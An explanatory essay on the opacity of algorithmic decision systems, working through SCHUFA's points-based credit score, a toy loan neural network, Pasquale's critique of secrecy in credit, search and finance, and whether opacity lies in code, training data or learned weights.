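# Opacity of deep learning systems and the demand for explainability: what black-box critiques claim and what they overlook

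## What makes an automated decision system a black box?

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a person or thing and returns a decision, or a score on which someone bases a decision. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and search engines to rank pages. A system is a black box to anyone who can observe its inputs and outputs but does not know how it gets from one to the other. The standard example is a refused loan, where the applicant knows what information they gave and what the decision was, but not how the system reached it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, a prominent critic, also uses the term in the sense of an aircraft's recording device.

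Across systems, the process that turns an input into a decision ranges from a one-line rule that any clerk could apply to a calculation involving hundreds of millions of numbers.

### Code, data and weights

Every automated system runs on source code, the instructions that people write, and the simplest systems consist of nothing else. For example, SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores banks and shops consult, calculates no score for a person who has an unpaid debt on file that counts as a payment default. It only tells the enquiring company that a default exists. Anyone who has read this rule can say why a given person received no score.

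Most lending decisions have to balance several factors, and developers usually use data to set how much each one counts. They gather training data, which consists of records of past borrowers, each with some features (items of information such as income or debt) and an outcome (repaid or not). They then write code that fixes the general form of the model but leaves certain numbers, called weights, open. The training code typically starts with arbitrary weights. It scores the past borrowers, compares the scores with whether they repaid, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times, until the error stops falling. The developers then freeze the weights, and the model turns a new applicant's features into a score by multiplying and adding.

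The lender still has to choose a cut-off. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat this as an ethical choice, because any cut-off means refusing some people who would have repaid and approving some who will not. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the weights' final values. So there may be no document explaining why income counts for as much as it does.

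A model with learned weights can still be easy to follow. In March 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported the launch of SCHUFA's new credit score, which runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA describes it as a plain sum of points over twelve criteria. Before the launch, *NextGen Scoring* (heise online) reported that SCHUFA would keep logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. SCHUFA wanted to remove, as far as possible, interactions, meaning cases in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

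The result is a table that a person can check by hand. Someone with no payment default gets 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two. For the age of the oldest bank contract (current accounts with an overdraft, credit cards, loans and the like), SCHUFA awards nothing in the first three months, 12 points after a year, 49 after ten years and 69 after twenty. A default settled a year ago therefore lowers the score by 129 points compared with a clean record, however long the person has had a bank contract. Oddly, a person with no bank contract gets 18 points, so opening a first account with an overdraft lowers that part of the score to zero. SCHUFA's reason is that someone without an account cannot overdraw it. People may or may not find that convincing, but they can see the rule and dispute it.

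Making the points visible has not ended confusion about scores. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, and found reports that scores had dropped at the changeover, sometimes sharply, without any apparent change in behaviour. The new table shows how a score adds up, but not why an older formula, which these people never saw, had rated them better. The older scores are also still in use. SCHUFA says that around 25 percent of its industry-score customers have switched, and expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026.

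### A loan network small enough to read

A neural network differs from a points table in having intermediate steps. It first combines the features into a set of in-between values, then combines those, often through many layers, before it arrives at a score. A toy version with two in-between values is enough to show what this does. Let x be the applicant's income and d the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and let m be the number of missed payments. The network computes:

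h1 = max(0, x − d)

h2 = max(0, d + m − 2)

score = h1 − 2·h2

The lender approves any score of at least 1. An applicant with an income of €30,000, debts of €20,000 and one missed payment has x = 3, d = 2 and m = 1. Then h1 and h2 are both 1, and the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the lender refuses the application.

The values h1 and h2 are activations. They exist only while the network processes this applicant, and the next applicant will produce different ones. The weights stay the same for every applicant. Here they are the numbers by which the network multiplies x, d, m, h1 and h2, and the constants it adds, such as the −2 in the second line. There are eleven, counting zeros such as the weight of income in h2. They are made up for this example, but training would set them in a real network.

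The expression "max(0, …)" means that a negative result becomes zero, and it does most of the interesting work. Without it the three lines would collapse into one, x − 3d − 2m + 4, which is a points score like SCHUFA's. With it, the same missed payment can matter a lot or not at all:

| Income x | Debt d | Missed payments m | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refused |
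| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approved |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | approved |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | approved |

For the applicant with €20,000 of debt, one missed payment lowers the score by two points, which is enough to lose the loan. For an applicant with the same income and no debt, it doesn't lower the score at all. The effect of a missed payment depends on how much debt the applicant has, and this is the kind of interaction that SCHUFA set out to remove.

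Every weight and activation is shown here, so a patient reader can work out what the network would do with any applicant. The reader can also name the intermediate values. h1 looks like income left over after debt, and h2 looks like debt and missed payments beyond what the lender will tolerate. These names are the reader's interpretation of the arithmetic.

Credit models can be far larger than a network with three input features. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million people. Its core is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, with 330 million weights in 24 layers. The full system was trained on 203 million rows of data. Its inputs are 291 conventional features plus the customer's transactions, each broken up into codes for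 the amount, the date and the words of the description. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the rival bank Revolut with up to a billion weights, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, and reports tests of them on credit scoring, among other tasks.

The banks' engineers can print out any of these numbers, just as in the toy network. But reading a billion weights at one per second would take nearly 32 years and teach the reader little. A weight in the toy network has a meaning because one can see everything it connects to. In a large network each weight acts through thousands of others, and Zednik notes that what a network has learned to represent often does not map neatly onto individual weights. Someone asking why a customer was a bad risk would want an answer like "spending rises sharply before each payday", and no single weight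 corresponds to that.

According to Braithwaite and colleagues, most credit models in production still rely on hand-built features and on methods such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small branching rules. SCHUFA lists gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression among the methods it uses for credit scoring. A gradient-boosted model is not a neural network, but a sum over so many small trees can still be hard to follow.

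### Opaque to whom, and answerable to whom

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Even the toy network is a black box to the applicant who receives only a letter, though not to the engineer who has the three formulas. Under a widely used definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowing how it works. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of learned models.

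Which elements of a system matter to a person depends on that person's role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles, which Zednik applies to a loan system. A bank teller has to know what format to use for a date of birth. The employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors led to the refusal. A regulator's examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with default. Past customers whose records were used to train the system may want to know what data the bank holds on them, and the engineers need to know which internal quantities to change when something goes wrong. A full list of weights would be of some use to the engineers but almost none to the others.

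Sometimes people could easily be told the reasons for a decision but are not. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a bank that tells an applicant "the system has decided" although it could find out the reasons. This opacity has more to do with power than with mathematics, which is why critics of black boxes talk so much about accountability.

Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in public administration research. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a refused loan, the actor is the lender, since a model cannot have obligations. The forum might be a court, a financial supervisor or an ombudsman, and the conduct includes the choice to use this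 model with this cut-off. The consequence may be a fine, an order to decide again, or only bad publicity. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen get results without the power to impose any. Those who have applied the definition to machine learning have asked who should sit in the forum, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues for including the people harmed or their representatives.

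Bovens is clear that openness alone is not enough for accountability on this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A lender could publish every weight it uses and still answer to nobody. Accountability also seems possible without public transparency. SCHUFA states that it has disclosed its scoring procedures to the responsible data protection authority. A regulator with that access, the competence to use it and the power to act could hold a company to account over a formula that the public never sees.

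People who ask for an "explanation" of such a system may want any of six things:

- *Recourse* is knowing what to change in order to get a better decision next time, and it is typically the refused applicant who wants it.
- *Contestation* is challenging a past decision as wrong and seeking its reversal, which applicants do, often with help from a lawyer or a consumer adviser.
- *Justification* means reasons why a decision rule, or its use, is acceptable, as opposed to a description of how it works; applicants ask for it, and so do courts and the wider public.
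- *Debugging* is finding and repairing faults in the model, the business of the engineers who build it.
- An *audit* is a systematic test of the system by someone other than its operator, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist (banks also use the word for their own internal reviews).
- *Oversight* is supervision of a system in use by people who can step in, from the loan officer with the authority to override a score to the public body that can order a lender to stop.

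The same applicant can want several of these at once. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as valid and tries to change the circumstances behind it, while someone who contests it presumes that it was a mistake. If the refused applicant in the toy network really did miss a payment, it helps to learn that a clean record would have raised the score to 1. If the payment was on time, the applicant needs to see that the lender's file has m = 1, and needs somebody with the power to correct it. Neither piece of information explains why h2 should count double, which is the question of justification here. Müller thinks that people who ask "why?" when a bank turns them down usually want reasons of this kind, and that a causal account of the calculation does not supply them.

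These wishes can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's worry that applicants who understand a scoring system too well will game it. Explanations have also generally not reached the people with the most at stake. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanation methods were used mainly by machine learning engineers to debug their own models.

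## What do the critics argue about reputation, search and finance?

The best-known argument against black boxes starts with people who receive no explanation at all. Frank Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, examines three kinds of business that rate and rank: credit bureaus and data brokers, which deal in people's reputations; search engines and social networks; and finance. In *Interview on the Black Box Society* (Joseph and Pasquale, 2014), he recalls that the project grew out of stories he collected from people who felt Google had treated them unfairly, for instance by dropping their site from its results.

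Pasquale argues mostly through cases, but the reasoning that connects them runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms gather data about people and turn it into scores, rankings and risk estimates, which help to decide who gets a loan, a job or an audience.
2. The firms hide how they do this from the people concerned, and largely from regulators too.
3. Nobody outside can check a hidden method for error, for bias or for self-dealing (a firm serving its own interests while claiming to be neutral).
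4. A firm has to answer for its judgements only if somebody outside can check them.

Conclusion: these firms hold power over people without having to answer for it.

Much of the book's political force comes from its claim that companies have often created this ignorance on purpose. Pasquale suspects that financiers keep their dealings obscure to avoid regulation. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, wrote in 2011 that nobody, including regulators, gets more than a glimpse of how even the simplest modern financial systems work. If that were unavoidable, regulating them would have little point. But Pasquale notes that laws on trade secrets and confidentiality determine much of what outsiders can find out about a company, and legislatures can change those laws.

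### Secrecy, obfuscation and opacity

Pasquale describes three strategies for keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a lock or a password, between outsiders and the information. Legal secrecy obliges people who have the information to keep it private. A bank employee, for example, may not tell friends how much a customer has in the bank. Obfuscation is a deliberate attempt to conceal information when secrecy has failed. Pasquale's example is a firm that answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents, so that the investigator wastes time searching them.

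A credit bureau could use all three by storing its formula on servers that outsiders cannot access, having its staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and answering a court order with all its internal emails.

Pasquale calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". A method is therefore opaque only if someone could make it understandable, a condition that Humphreys's broader definition doesn't include. In a note, Pasquale contrasts opacity with mystery, which, following the writer G. K. Chesterton, he takes to be something nobody can ever solve.

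He accepts that some secrecy is justified, since terrorists should not learn exactly what security agencies are looking for. But he objects that companies know more and more about individuals, while individuals learn very little about what the companies do with that knowledge. He compares this imbalance to a one-way mirror.

### Marriage counselling, a vanished website and the mortgage market

In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, filed a complaint against the credit card company CompuCredit. In *The Scored Society*, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale (2014) cite the case as an example of behavioural scoring, in which a card company rates customers as credit risks because they used their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. Early in *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale asks whether a card company should be allowed to raise a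 couple's interest rate because they see a marriage counsellor and, if so, whether cardholders should know.

A customer in this position sees the card's terms get worse but cannot connect the change with the counsellor's bill. The rule may predict defaults quite well, since couples who separate often run into money trouble. A cardholder who knew about it could still object that a lender should not punish people for seeking help. They could also pay the counsellor in cash, which would protect their interest rate and make the rule less useful to the company.

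In the interview, Pasquale also worries about scores that help cause what they predict. Suppose a lender charges 15 percent interest to anyone who has defaulted before, whether the person refused to pay or had a medical emergency in the family. An unfairly high rate may have caused the earlier default, and the new rate makes another one more likely. If the borrower defaults again, the record will seem to confirm the score. Pasquale describes this as laundering biased decisions into scores that look objective.

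His chapter on search covers complaints like that of Foundem, a British search engine. James Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* (2014) recounts how its co-founder, Adam Raff, accused Google in the *New York Times* in December 2009 of slanting its results towards its own services. Raff wrote that Foundem had in effect "disappeared" from the internet when Google demoted it, and he called on the government to impose "search neutrality".

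There are at least three possible explanations for such a fall in the rankings. Foundem's pages may have been of little use to searchers. Google may have applied an honest rule that happened to hit a useful site. Or Google may have pushed down a rival. The ranking looks the same from outside in each case, and this is why Pasquale thinks that nobody can judge Google's good faith without knowing what it does when it ranks sites. Google has a reason for its secrecy, which is that website owners who knew the formula would game it. But the same secrecy would also cover up self-dealing. (The European Commission later investigated Google's treatment of rival shopping services, with legal powers that Raff did not have.)

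Some of the examples from this domain in *The Black Box Society* involve no ranking formula. Alan Rubel (2016), in a review of the book, mentions Apple's refusal to sell an app that mapped US drone strikes, a decision that involved human judgement. The developers could not tell whether Apple had applied a standard policy fairly or had acted from political motives.

In finance, Pasquale's main example is the computer models the industry used to assess mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis. The issuer of such a security pools many home loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. In an invented case with two loans, each has a 10 percent chance of default, and an investor buys a security that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If a fall in house prices would make both borrowers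 default together, it is 10 percent. An investor who does not know which assumption the seller made could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of ten.

Real securities pooled far more loans, and dealers repackaged parts of them into further securities. According to Rubel's account of the chapter, the models underestimated the risks and were too complex for any individual analyst, let alone an individual investor, to understand. People trusted the outputs anyway, which allowed wishful thinking and let traders use the models to justify sharp practice. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who shared a conference panel with Pasquale in 2013, took this misuse to be the main point. His *Occupy algorithms* (2013) summarises Pasquale as arguing, "to oversimplify", that the financial industry had abused algorithms to justify arbitrary practices and evade regulation.

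When the banking system nearly collapsed, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept key terms of its support secret. Journalists did not uncover the full scale of that support until late 2011. By then Congress had debated and passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, without the public knowing how much help the banks had received. In 2013 a former member of the board that sets US accounting standards told two investigators that he no longer trusted bank accounting.

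### What Pasquale would change

Pasquale wants companies to make important decisions intelligible to independent reviewers soon, and to put them on the public record over the following years and decades. In an earlier article he had called for "qualified transparency", which means disclosure only to trusted examiners. An examiner bound to confidentiality could check whether Google favours its own services without showing spammers how to manipulate search results. Pasquale cites a precedent in US health care, where regulators hire technically skilled contractors to detect fraud.

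Other proposals have less to do with openness. Rubel lists limits on the information employers may use in hiring, broader anti-discrimination law, and better-funded financial enforcement with more prosecutions. Pasquale also wants public alternatives to private search engines, banks and credit scores. He admits that his reforms would take time and money, and that consumers would probably bear part of the cost. A credit bureau, for example, would have to pay people to spot negative entries that are less believable than the people they concern.

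Although Pasquale argues strongly against secrecy, he also doubts the value of disclosure. When governments required plain-language disclosure, he writes, financiers responded with more complicated transactions, so the documents might be complete but still useless to readers. A detailed investment prospectus can run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents that cite still more. Pasquale argues that regulators should limit complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He suspects that if a transaction is too complex to explain to outsiders, that may often be reason enough to prohibit it.

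A reviewer in The New Republic found these remedies half-hearted, arguing that black boxes exist to make a profit and that Pasquale relies on a government that already works closely with the companies he wants it to restrain. Pasquale supplies some evidence for this view himself. The FTC called its $22.5 million fine against Google a record, but by his reckoning it amounted to about four hours of the company's revenue. He attributes such small penalties partly to black boxes, because people cannot be outraged at what they cannot understand. The lobbying he describes elsewhere in the book could explain them equally well, since the FTC knew enough about Google's conduct to fine it but did not impose a penalty large enough to matter.

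### Due process, damage and whether to build at all

Citron and Pasquale focus on what people should be able to do about their scores. They point out that US credit law covers a person's credit history but does little to regulate how a bureau derives a score from it. People can have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, but they have nowhere to complain if the record is accurate and they think the formula treats one missed payment far too harshly.

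The critics borrow their remedy from due process, the American legal tradition that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. Regulators would test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness. Audit trails, meaning records of how a system reached each result, would guarantee notice. "Interactive modelling" would let consumers see how changes to their credit history would affect their score. A human reviewer would respond to serious objections. Interactive modelling mainly serves recourse, while notice and human review serve contestation.

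As part of their case for testing, Citron and Pasquale answer people who trust scores to correct themselves. Suppose a lender's system learns that customers who switch to generic products are often in financial distress, and so charges them more. Defenders of scoring say this does no harm to a thrifty but prosperous customer, whose other purchases will show that they have money. Citron and Pasquale reply that this may or may not be true, and that outsiders cannot rigorously test it while the methods remain secret.

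In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) lists opacity as one of three marks of a harmful model, along with scale, meaning that it affects many people, and the damage it does to them. She argues that such models tend to harm the poor and make the rich richer, and that people have no way to appeal when the results are wrong.

O'Neil's opening example is a school reform that began in Washington, D.C. in 2007 to help failing pupils. The district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" model, which predicts each pupil's test score from earlier results and other information, and scores the teacher on the difference between the predicted and actual results. Sarah Wysocki, a teacher praised by her principal and her pupils' parents, lost her job because of a low value-added score. She suspected that some of her pupils had arrived with inflated results because staff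 at their previous school had corrected the answer sheets.

Suppose a pupil's true level was 50 points, but cheating raised the recorded result to 65. If the pupil scores an honest 55 under a new teacher the next year, a model that uses the previous result as its prediction will attribute a 10-point loss to that teacher, although the pupil has gained 5. Reading the formula would not expose the mistake, because the formula works as its designers intended. Someone would have to examine the old answer sheets. Knowing the formula would still have helped Wysocki, since a teacher needs to know that the previous year's results matter before asking anyone to check them.

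In later work Pasquale moved further away from disclosure. *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) distinguishes two waves of criticism. Researchers in the first wave try to improve existing systems, for instance by making facial recognition work equally well on faces of every colour. Those in the second ask whether such systems should be used at all and, if so, who should govern them. A more accurate face scanner may just help a police force oppress people more effectively. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) Pasquale proposes, among other rules, that robots and AI systems should always indicate who created, controls and owns them. People would then know whom to complain to, even about a system that nobody could explain to them.

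### Does seeing a system help anyone to govern it?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's much-cited *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticises the assumption that a person who can see into a system can understand and govern it. It sets out ten limits of transparency. One is that revealing a harm may achieve nothing if the people who see it cannot make anyone act. Another is that a person can look at the parts of a system without learning how it behaves, and what they saw may be out of date a month later if the system keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford also warn that an organisation can hide important information by releasing too much of everything else.

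Pasquale had already made that last point with his 30 million pages, and he says repeatedly that transparency is not enough. So the criticism applies less to him than to campaigners who treat publication as the goal. It does apply to his prediction, which Rubel quotes, that pressure for change will mount as more of the black boxes come to light. Whether it mounts depends on who examines them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that there can be no algorithmic accountability without a "critical audience", people able and willing to question what they see. SCHUFA's points table has at least one such reader, the consumer federation vzbv, but many published formulas presumably have none.

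Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, institutions and software, not only the software. For a refused loan, that would include asking who collected the data, who set the cut-off, what the loan officer does when the score looks wrong, and whether anyone reads the appeals.

Anthony Longo and Olya Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, go further and reject the black-box metaphor. They argue that it assumes whatever is politically important about an algorithm is hidden inside it, so people who cannot see inside are powerless. They call this a category mistake, because knowing how a system works differs from knowing what is at stake in its use. They cite drivers who develop tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

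The example shows that people can learn a lot about a system by using it. But a driver who has worked out when to log on still cannot tell whether Uber pays some drivers less than others for the same trip. Finding that out would take records from many drivers. The objection also applies only loosely to Pasquale, because he mainly wants to expose the conduct of companies and the laws that protect it, and very little of this is inside an algorithm.

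Rubel questions whether reputation, search and finance belong in one argument. Secrecy about hiring scores matters partly because jobs are scarce and employers have more bargaining power, while secrecy about search matters because Google dominates the market. The causes of obscurity also differ. Rubel therefore finds it unclear what the three domains share besides obscurity, and why obscurity should be the thing to fix.

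Rubel distinguishes two reasons for wanting transparency. The first is that it may be useful, because people who understand their scores can improve them or because publicity puts pressure on companies. On this view transparency has to work, and if strict regulation protects people better, they may not need to see their scores at all. The second is that respect for persons may require that secret formulas not govern their lives. A company would then owe people an explanation even if it did them no practical good. Rubel thinks Pasquale's main argument relies on the first reason. That seems right for the remedies, though the book's language about dignity suggests that Pasquale also accepts the second.

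### From secret formulas to learned weights

Although people now cite the book in debates about deep learning, its cases are mostly secret scores, rules and contracts. In most of them somebody inside could have explained what happened:

| Case | What outsiders did not know | Why they did not know it | Could an insider have explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompuCredit | Which purchases counted against a customer | The company did not tell cardholders | Yes |
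| Foundem | Why its pages fell in the rankings | Google kept its methods secret | Probably, at least in outline |
| Mortgage securities | How likely a loss was | Complicated models and chains of contracts | Only in part |
| Federal Reserve support | Which banks got help, and on what terms | The central bank withheld the details | Yes |

Pasquale argues that outsiders find technology companies' methods hard to understand mainly because of real and legal secrecy, together with the scale of the operation, and less because of complexity. However large the web becomes, he writes, Google's engineers work on a "closed system", the company's own copies of the internet. Mortgage securities are the exception, because they were too complex for even the professionals to understand. The finance cases are therefore a better guide to deep learning than the Silicon Valley ones.

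The claim that firms score and rank people also applies to deep learning. Nubank's neural network, for example, does the same job as a traditional credit score.

The claim that firms hide their methods applies only partly to deep learning. A lender that uses a deep network can still hide the records it trained the network on, the outcome it trained the network to predict, the cut-off, and the results of its own tests. Trade secret law can protect these much as it protected the older formulas, and the lender could choose to reveal them. But it cannot reveal why the network marked down a particular customer if its own engineers do not know. This may not count as opacity in Pasquale's sense, since perhaps nobody can remedy it. Burrell, by contrast, counts both secrecy and the complexity of learned models among three forms of opacity.

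Citron and Pasquale anticipated some of this in 2014, when they described systems that would learn which adjustments had worked best, and then which measures of past success to rely on, with people playing a smaller and smaller part. But when they explain where bias comes from, they begin with programmers who write their own values into the source code, and only then turn to inaccurate and biased data. With learned weights, the data deserve more of the attention, because an engineer with no prejudice can train a biased model on biased records, and nobody will find the bias by reading the code.

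Error, bias and self-dealing call for different kinds of checking, which affects the claim that outsiders cannot check a hidden method. To favour its own shopping pages, a search company normally has to instruct its engineers or set up its training program to do so, and this leaves traces that a court can demand to see. Bias can enter a learned model without anyone intending or knowing it. The company's files may then contain no sign of it, so an examiner has to run the model on test cases, such as pairs of applicants who differ in only one feature. Citron and Pasquale's proposal that regulators should test scoring systems therefore suits deep learning better than any proposal to read the formula.

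Investigators have learned a good deal about lenders, search engines and social media feeds from outside, so the claim that outsiders cannot check a hidden method is too strong even for the older systems. Pasquale observes that few people understand a car engine, but anyone can judge whether the car gets them to their destination. He thinks scores are harder to judge this way. For loans, there is good reason to agree. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so not even the lender finds out whether the refusal was a mistake, and publishing the formula or the weights would not change that.

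A lender can still be accountable for using a network it does not understand. A court or regulator can ask what tests the lender ran, what it did about the errors it found, and why it chose this model over a simpler one. But if the law required lenders to give reasons only when they knew them, a lender would gain by switching to a model it could not explain. That would repeat, perhaps unintentionally, the pattern Pasquale saw in finance, where disclosure rules led to more complexity.

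His proposal to limit complexity is the part of the book most relevant to deep learning. It is more moderate than it first sounds, because he would have regulators step in only where complexity brings no substantial gain in efficiency. A bank could keep a network that nobody can follow if it predicted defaults much better than a points table did. If the two did about equally well, the bank would have to use the points table.

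## Does the opacity lie in the code, the data or the learned weights?

A regulator who wants to limit complexity first has to find out where it is. A company can keep its source code, training data and learned weights secret, but an outsider who obtains them learns something different from each. The code contains what people decided, such as which features to use. The data contain the examples used in training. With the weights, the outsider can run the model and see what it does with any input, but usually can't explain why it produces a given output.

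Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) divides opacity into three forms by cause rather than by location. The first two are secrecy and technical illiteracy. The third is the complexity of learned models, or more exactly a mismatch between how training optimises a model, by adjusting very many numbers at once, and how people reason about meaning.

Secrecy and the mismatch can each affect both the code and the weights. Companies keep weights secret as well as code, and a body of code can be too large for experts to follow. Anyone who asks for "transparency" therefore has to say which layer they mean and what makes it opaque.

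### What the code contains

A learned system needs at least two programs, one that trains the model and one that runs it on new cases and acts on the result. Companies usually keep both from outsiders to protect trade secrets or to prevent people from gaming the system, but their own engineers can read them.

Suppose the lender with the toy network publishes everything its programmers wrote. Readers will find that the model uses income, debt and missed payments, that it computes two in-between values, and that the lender approves a score of at least 1. They will also find what the training program counts as a default, say a payment ninety days late in the first year. People chose all of this, and an applicant can dispute it, for example by arguing that a borrower who pays late but in full should not count as a default.

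Readers won't find the eleven weights in the code, though, because the training program saves them in a separate file. Another bank could run the same program on its own records and end up refusing different people.

Most applicants could not read the programs, which is Burrell's second form of opacity. Education is one remedy, but a consumer group or a newspaper can also hire someone who reads code. The size of the code is harder to deal with, because a large platform may have hundreds of thousands of lines, written over many years by people who have since left.

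Even complete code doesn't show how a program ran on a given day. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, and how the program ran, including the hardware and input data. Publishing code helps with the first two. To find out why a lender refused someone a loan last March, an investigator also needs the settings and the applicant's record as they stood at the time.

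### What the data contain

Companies have better reasons to withhold training data than to withhold code. A bank cannot publish its customers' loan histories without exposing their finances, even if it has no trade secret to protect.

An examiner with confidential access can find faults in the data that don't appear in the code. If a bank's staff used to turn away nearly everyone from one district, the records will contain few borrowers from there, and what the model learns from those few will affect every later applicant from the district. Some labels may also be wrong, for example where the bank recorded loans as defaults because of its own processing errors.

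The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers data much more important than code in recommendation systems. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), he explains that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The algorithm only extracts patterns that are already in the data.

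Nubank's training data has 203 million rows, too many for anyone to read, but each row makes sense by itself, and an examiner can count, sample and search them. Size is therefore less of an obstacle than it is with weights. Examining the data also takes skill, since someone has to know what a column of internal codes stands for and which groups of people ought to appear in the data.

Müller mentions a proposal for a standard "datasheet" that would describe a data set and make its biases easier to identify. A bank could publish a sheet stating who collected its records, over which years, and whom the records leave out, without releasing any customer's file.

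Reading the sheet or the records would not show anyone which patterns the model had learned. Burrell's third form of opacity arises here. A data set may be huge but comprehensible, and the code may be clearly written, yet their interaction can produce a model that nobody can follow.

### Burrell's digits and spam

Burrell's first demonstration uses a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Two training runs on the same images gave two different sets of weights, because training starts from random numbers. Neither run divided the task into steps a person might choose, such as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

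Different weights do not always mean different decisions. In the toy loan network, a second training run might double the weights inside h1 and halve the weight that h1 gets in the score:

h1 = max(0, 2x − 2d)

score = 0.5·h1 − 2·h2

Every applicant gets the same score as before, so the larger number in front of x does not show that income has more influence in this version. A reader can interpret that number only together with the one that comes after it, and a deep network has many such stages.

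The second demonstration is a spam filter with a dictionary of 1,899 words. The filter ignores word order. It adds up the weights of the dictionary words that occur in an email and classifies the email as spam if the total is high enough. The word "our" has a weight of 0.50. "Nigeria" has a weight of about −0.002, so it counts very slightly against spam, although many people would pick it as the most telling word in an email from a supposed Nigerian official offering to share a fortune. When Burrell removed the mention of money and the word "please" from one scam email, the filter no longer classified it as spam.

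This filter is a weighted sum, like SCHUFA's points table, and its 1,899 numbers would fit on a few dozen pages. Anyone with the list can work out how the filter will classify an email and which words are responsible. So it is hardly a black box in the sense that nobody can trace how the input leads to the output.

A spam filter's weights describe its rule completely but don't justify it. A person could give a reason for calling an email spam, such as that a stranger is promising money in return for bank details. The lack of such a reason may not matter much in a spam filter, which only has to work. But an applicant who was refused a loan because of the word "our" in a covering letter would have good reason to complain, even though the explanation was complete.

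Burrell's third form therefore covers two problems that can occur separately. A calculation may have too many steps for a person to follow, or a person may be able to follow it and still not find a sensible reason in it.

### How a network learns, and what it has learned

Philosophers first discussed the problem of too many steps in connection with computer simulations. In a 2004 passage that Doboszewski and Elder quote, Humphreys called many simulations opaque because nobody can directly check most of the steps between the starting state and the result. By this standard, Burrell's spam filter is transparent, since a patient person can check every addition. Nubank's network is opaque because scoring one customer takes far more steps than anyone could check in a reasonable time.

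In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. By testing a bank's network, engineers might establish that it has learned to lower a customer's score for late-night purchases. They might still have no idea when or why that pattern formed during training, given the records and starting weights used.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) examine "learning opacity", by which they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. Engineers with full access can save every weight at every step and still find the results puzzling. One example is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.

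Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature and name three properties that make both hard to understand: small differences at the start can grow into large ones, the parts affect one another through feedback, and the process is sensitive to its surroundings, which for a network means the training data.

A model with two weights is enough to show the first two properties. Let the model multiply its input by a and then by b, and suppose that in every training example the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. Any pair of weights with ab = 1 then fits perfectly. Each training step changes the weights as follows, where r is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps:

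change in a = r · (1 − ab) · b

change in b = r · (1 − ab) · a

The change in a depends on b, and the change in b depends on a, which creates feedback. If both start at 0.1, both rise until they are close to 1. If both start at −0.1, both fall until they are close to −1. The gap between the two runs in each weight has grown from 0.2 to about 2, although the two finished models give identical outputs. If both start at exactly 0, neither changes. Stein and Raidl use the example of a ball on the peak of a roof, where a tiny difference in position decides which side it rolls down.

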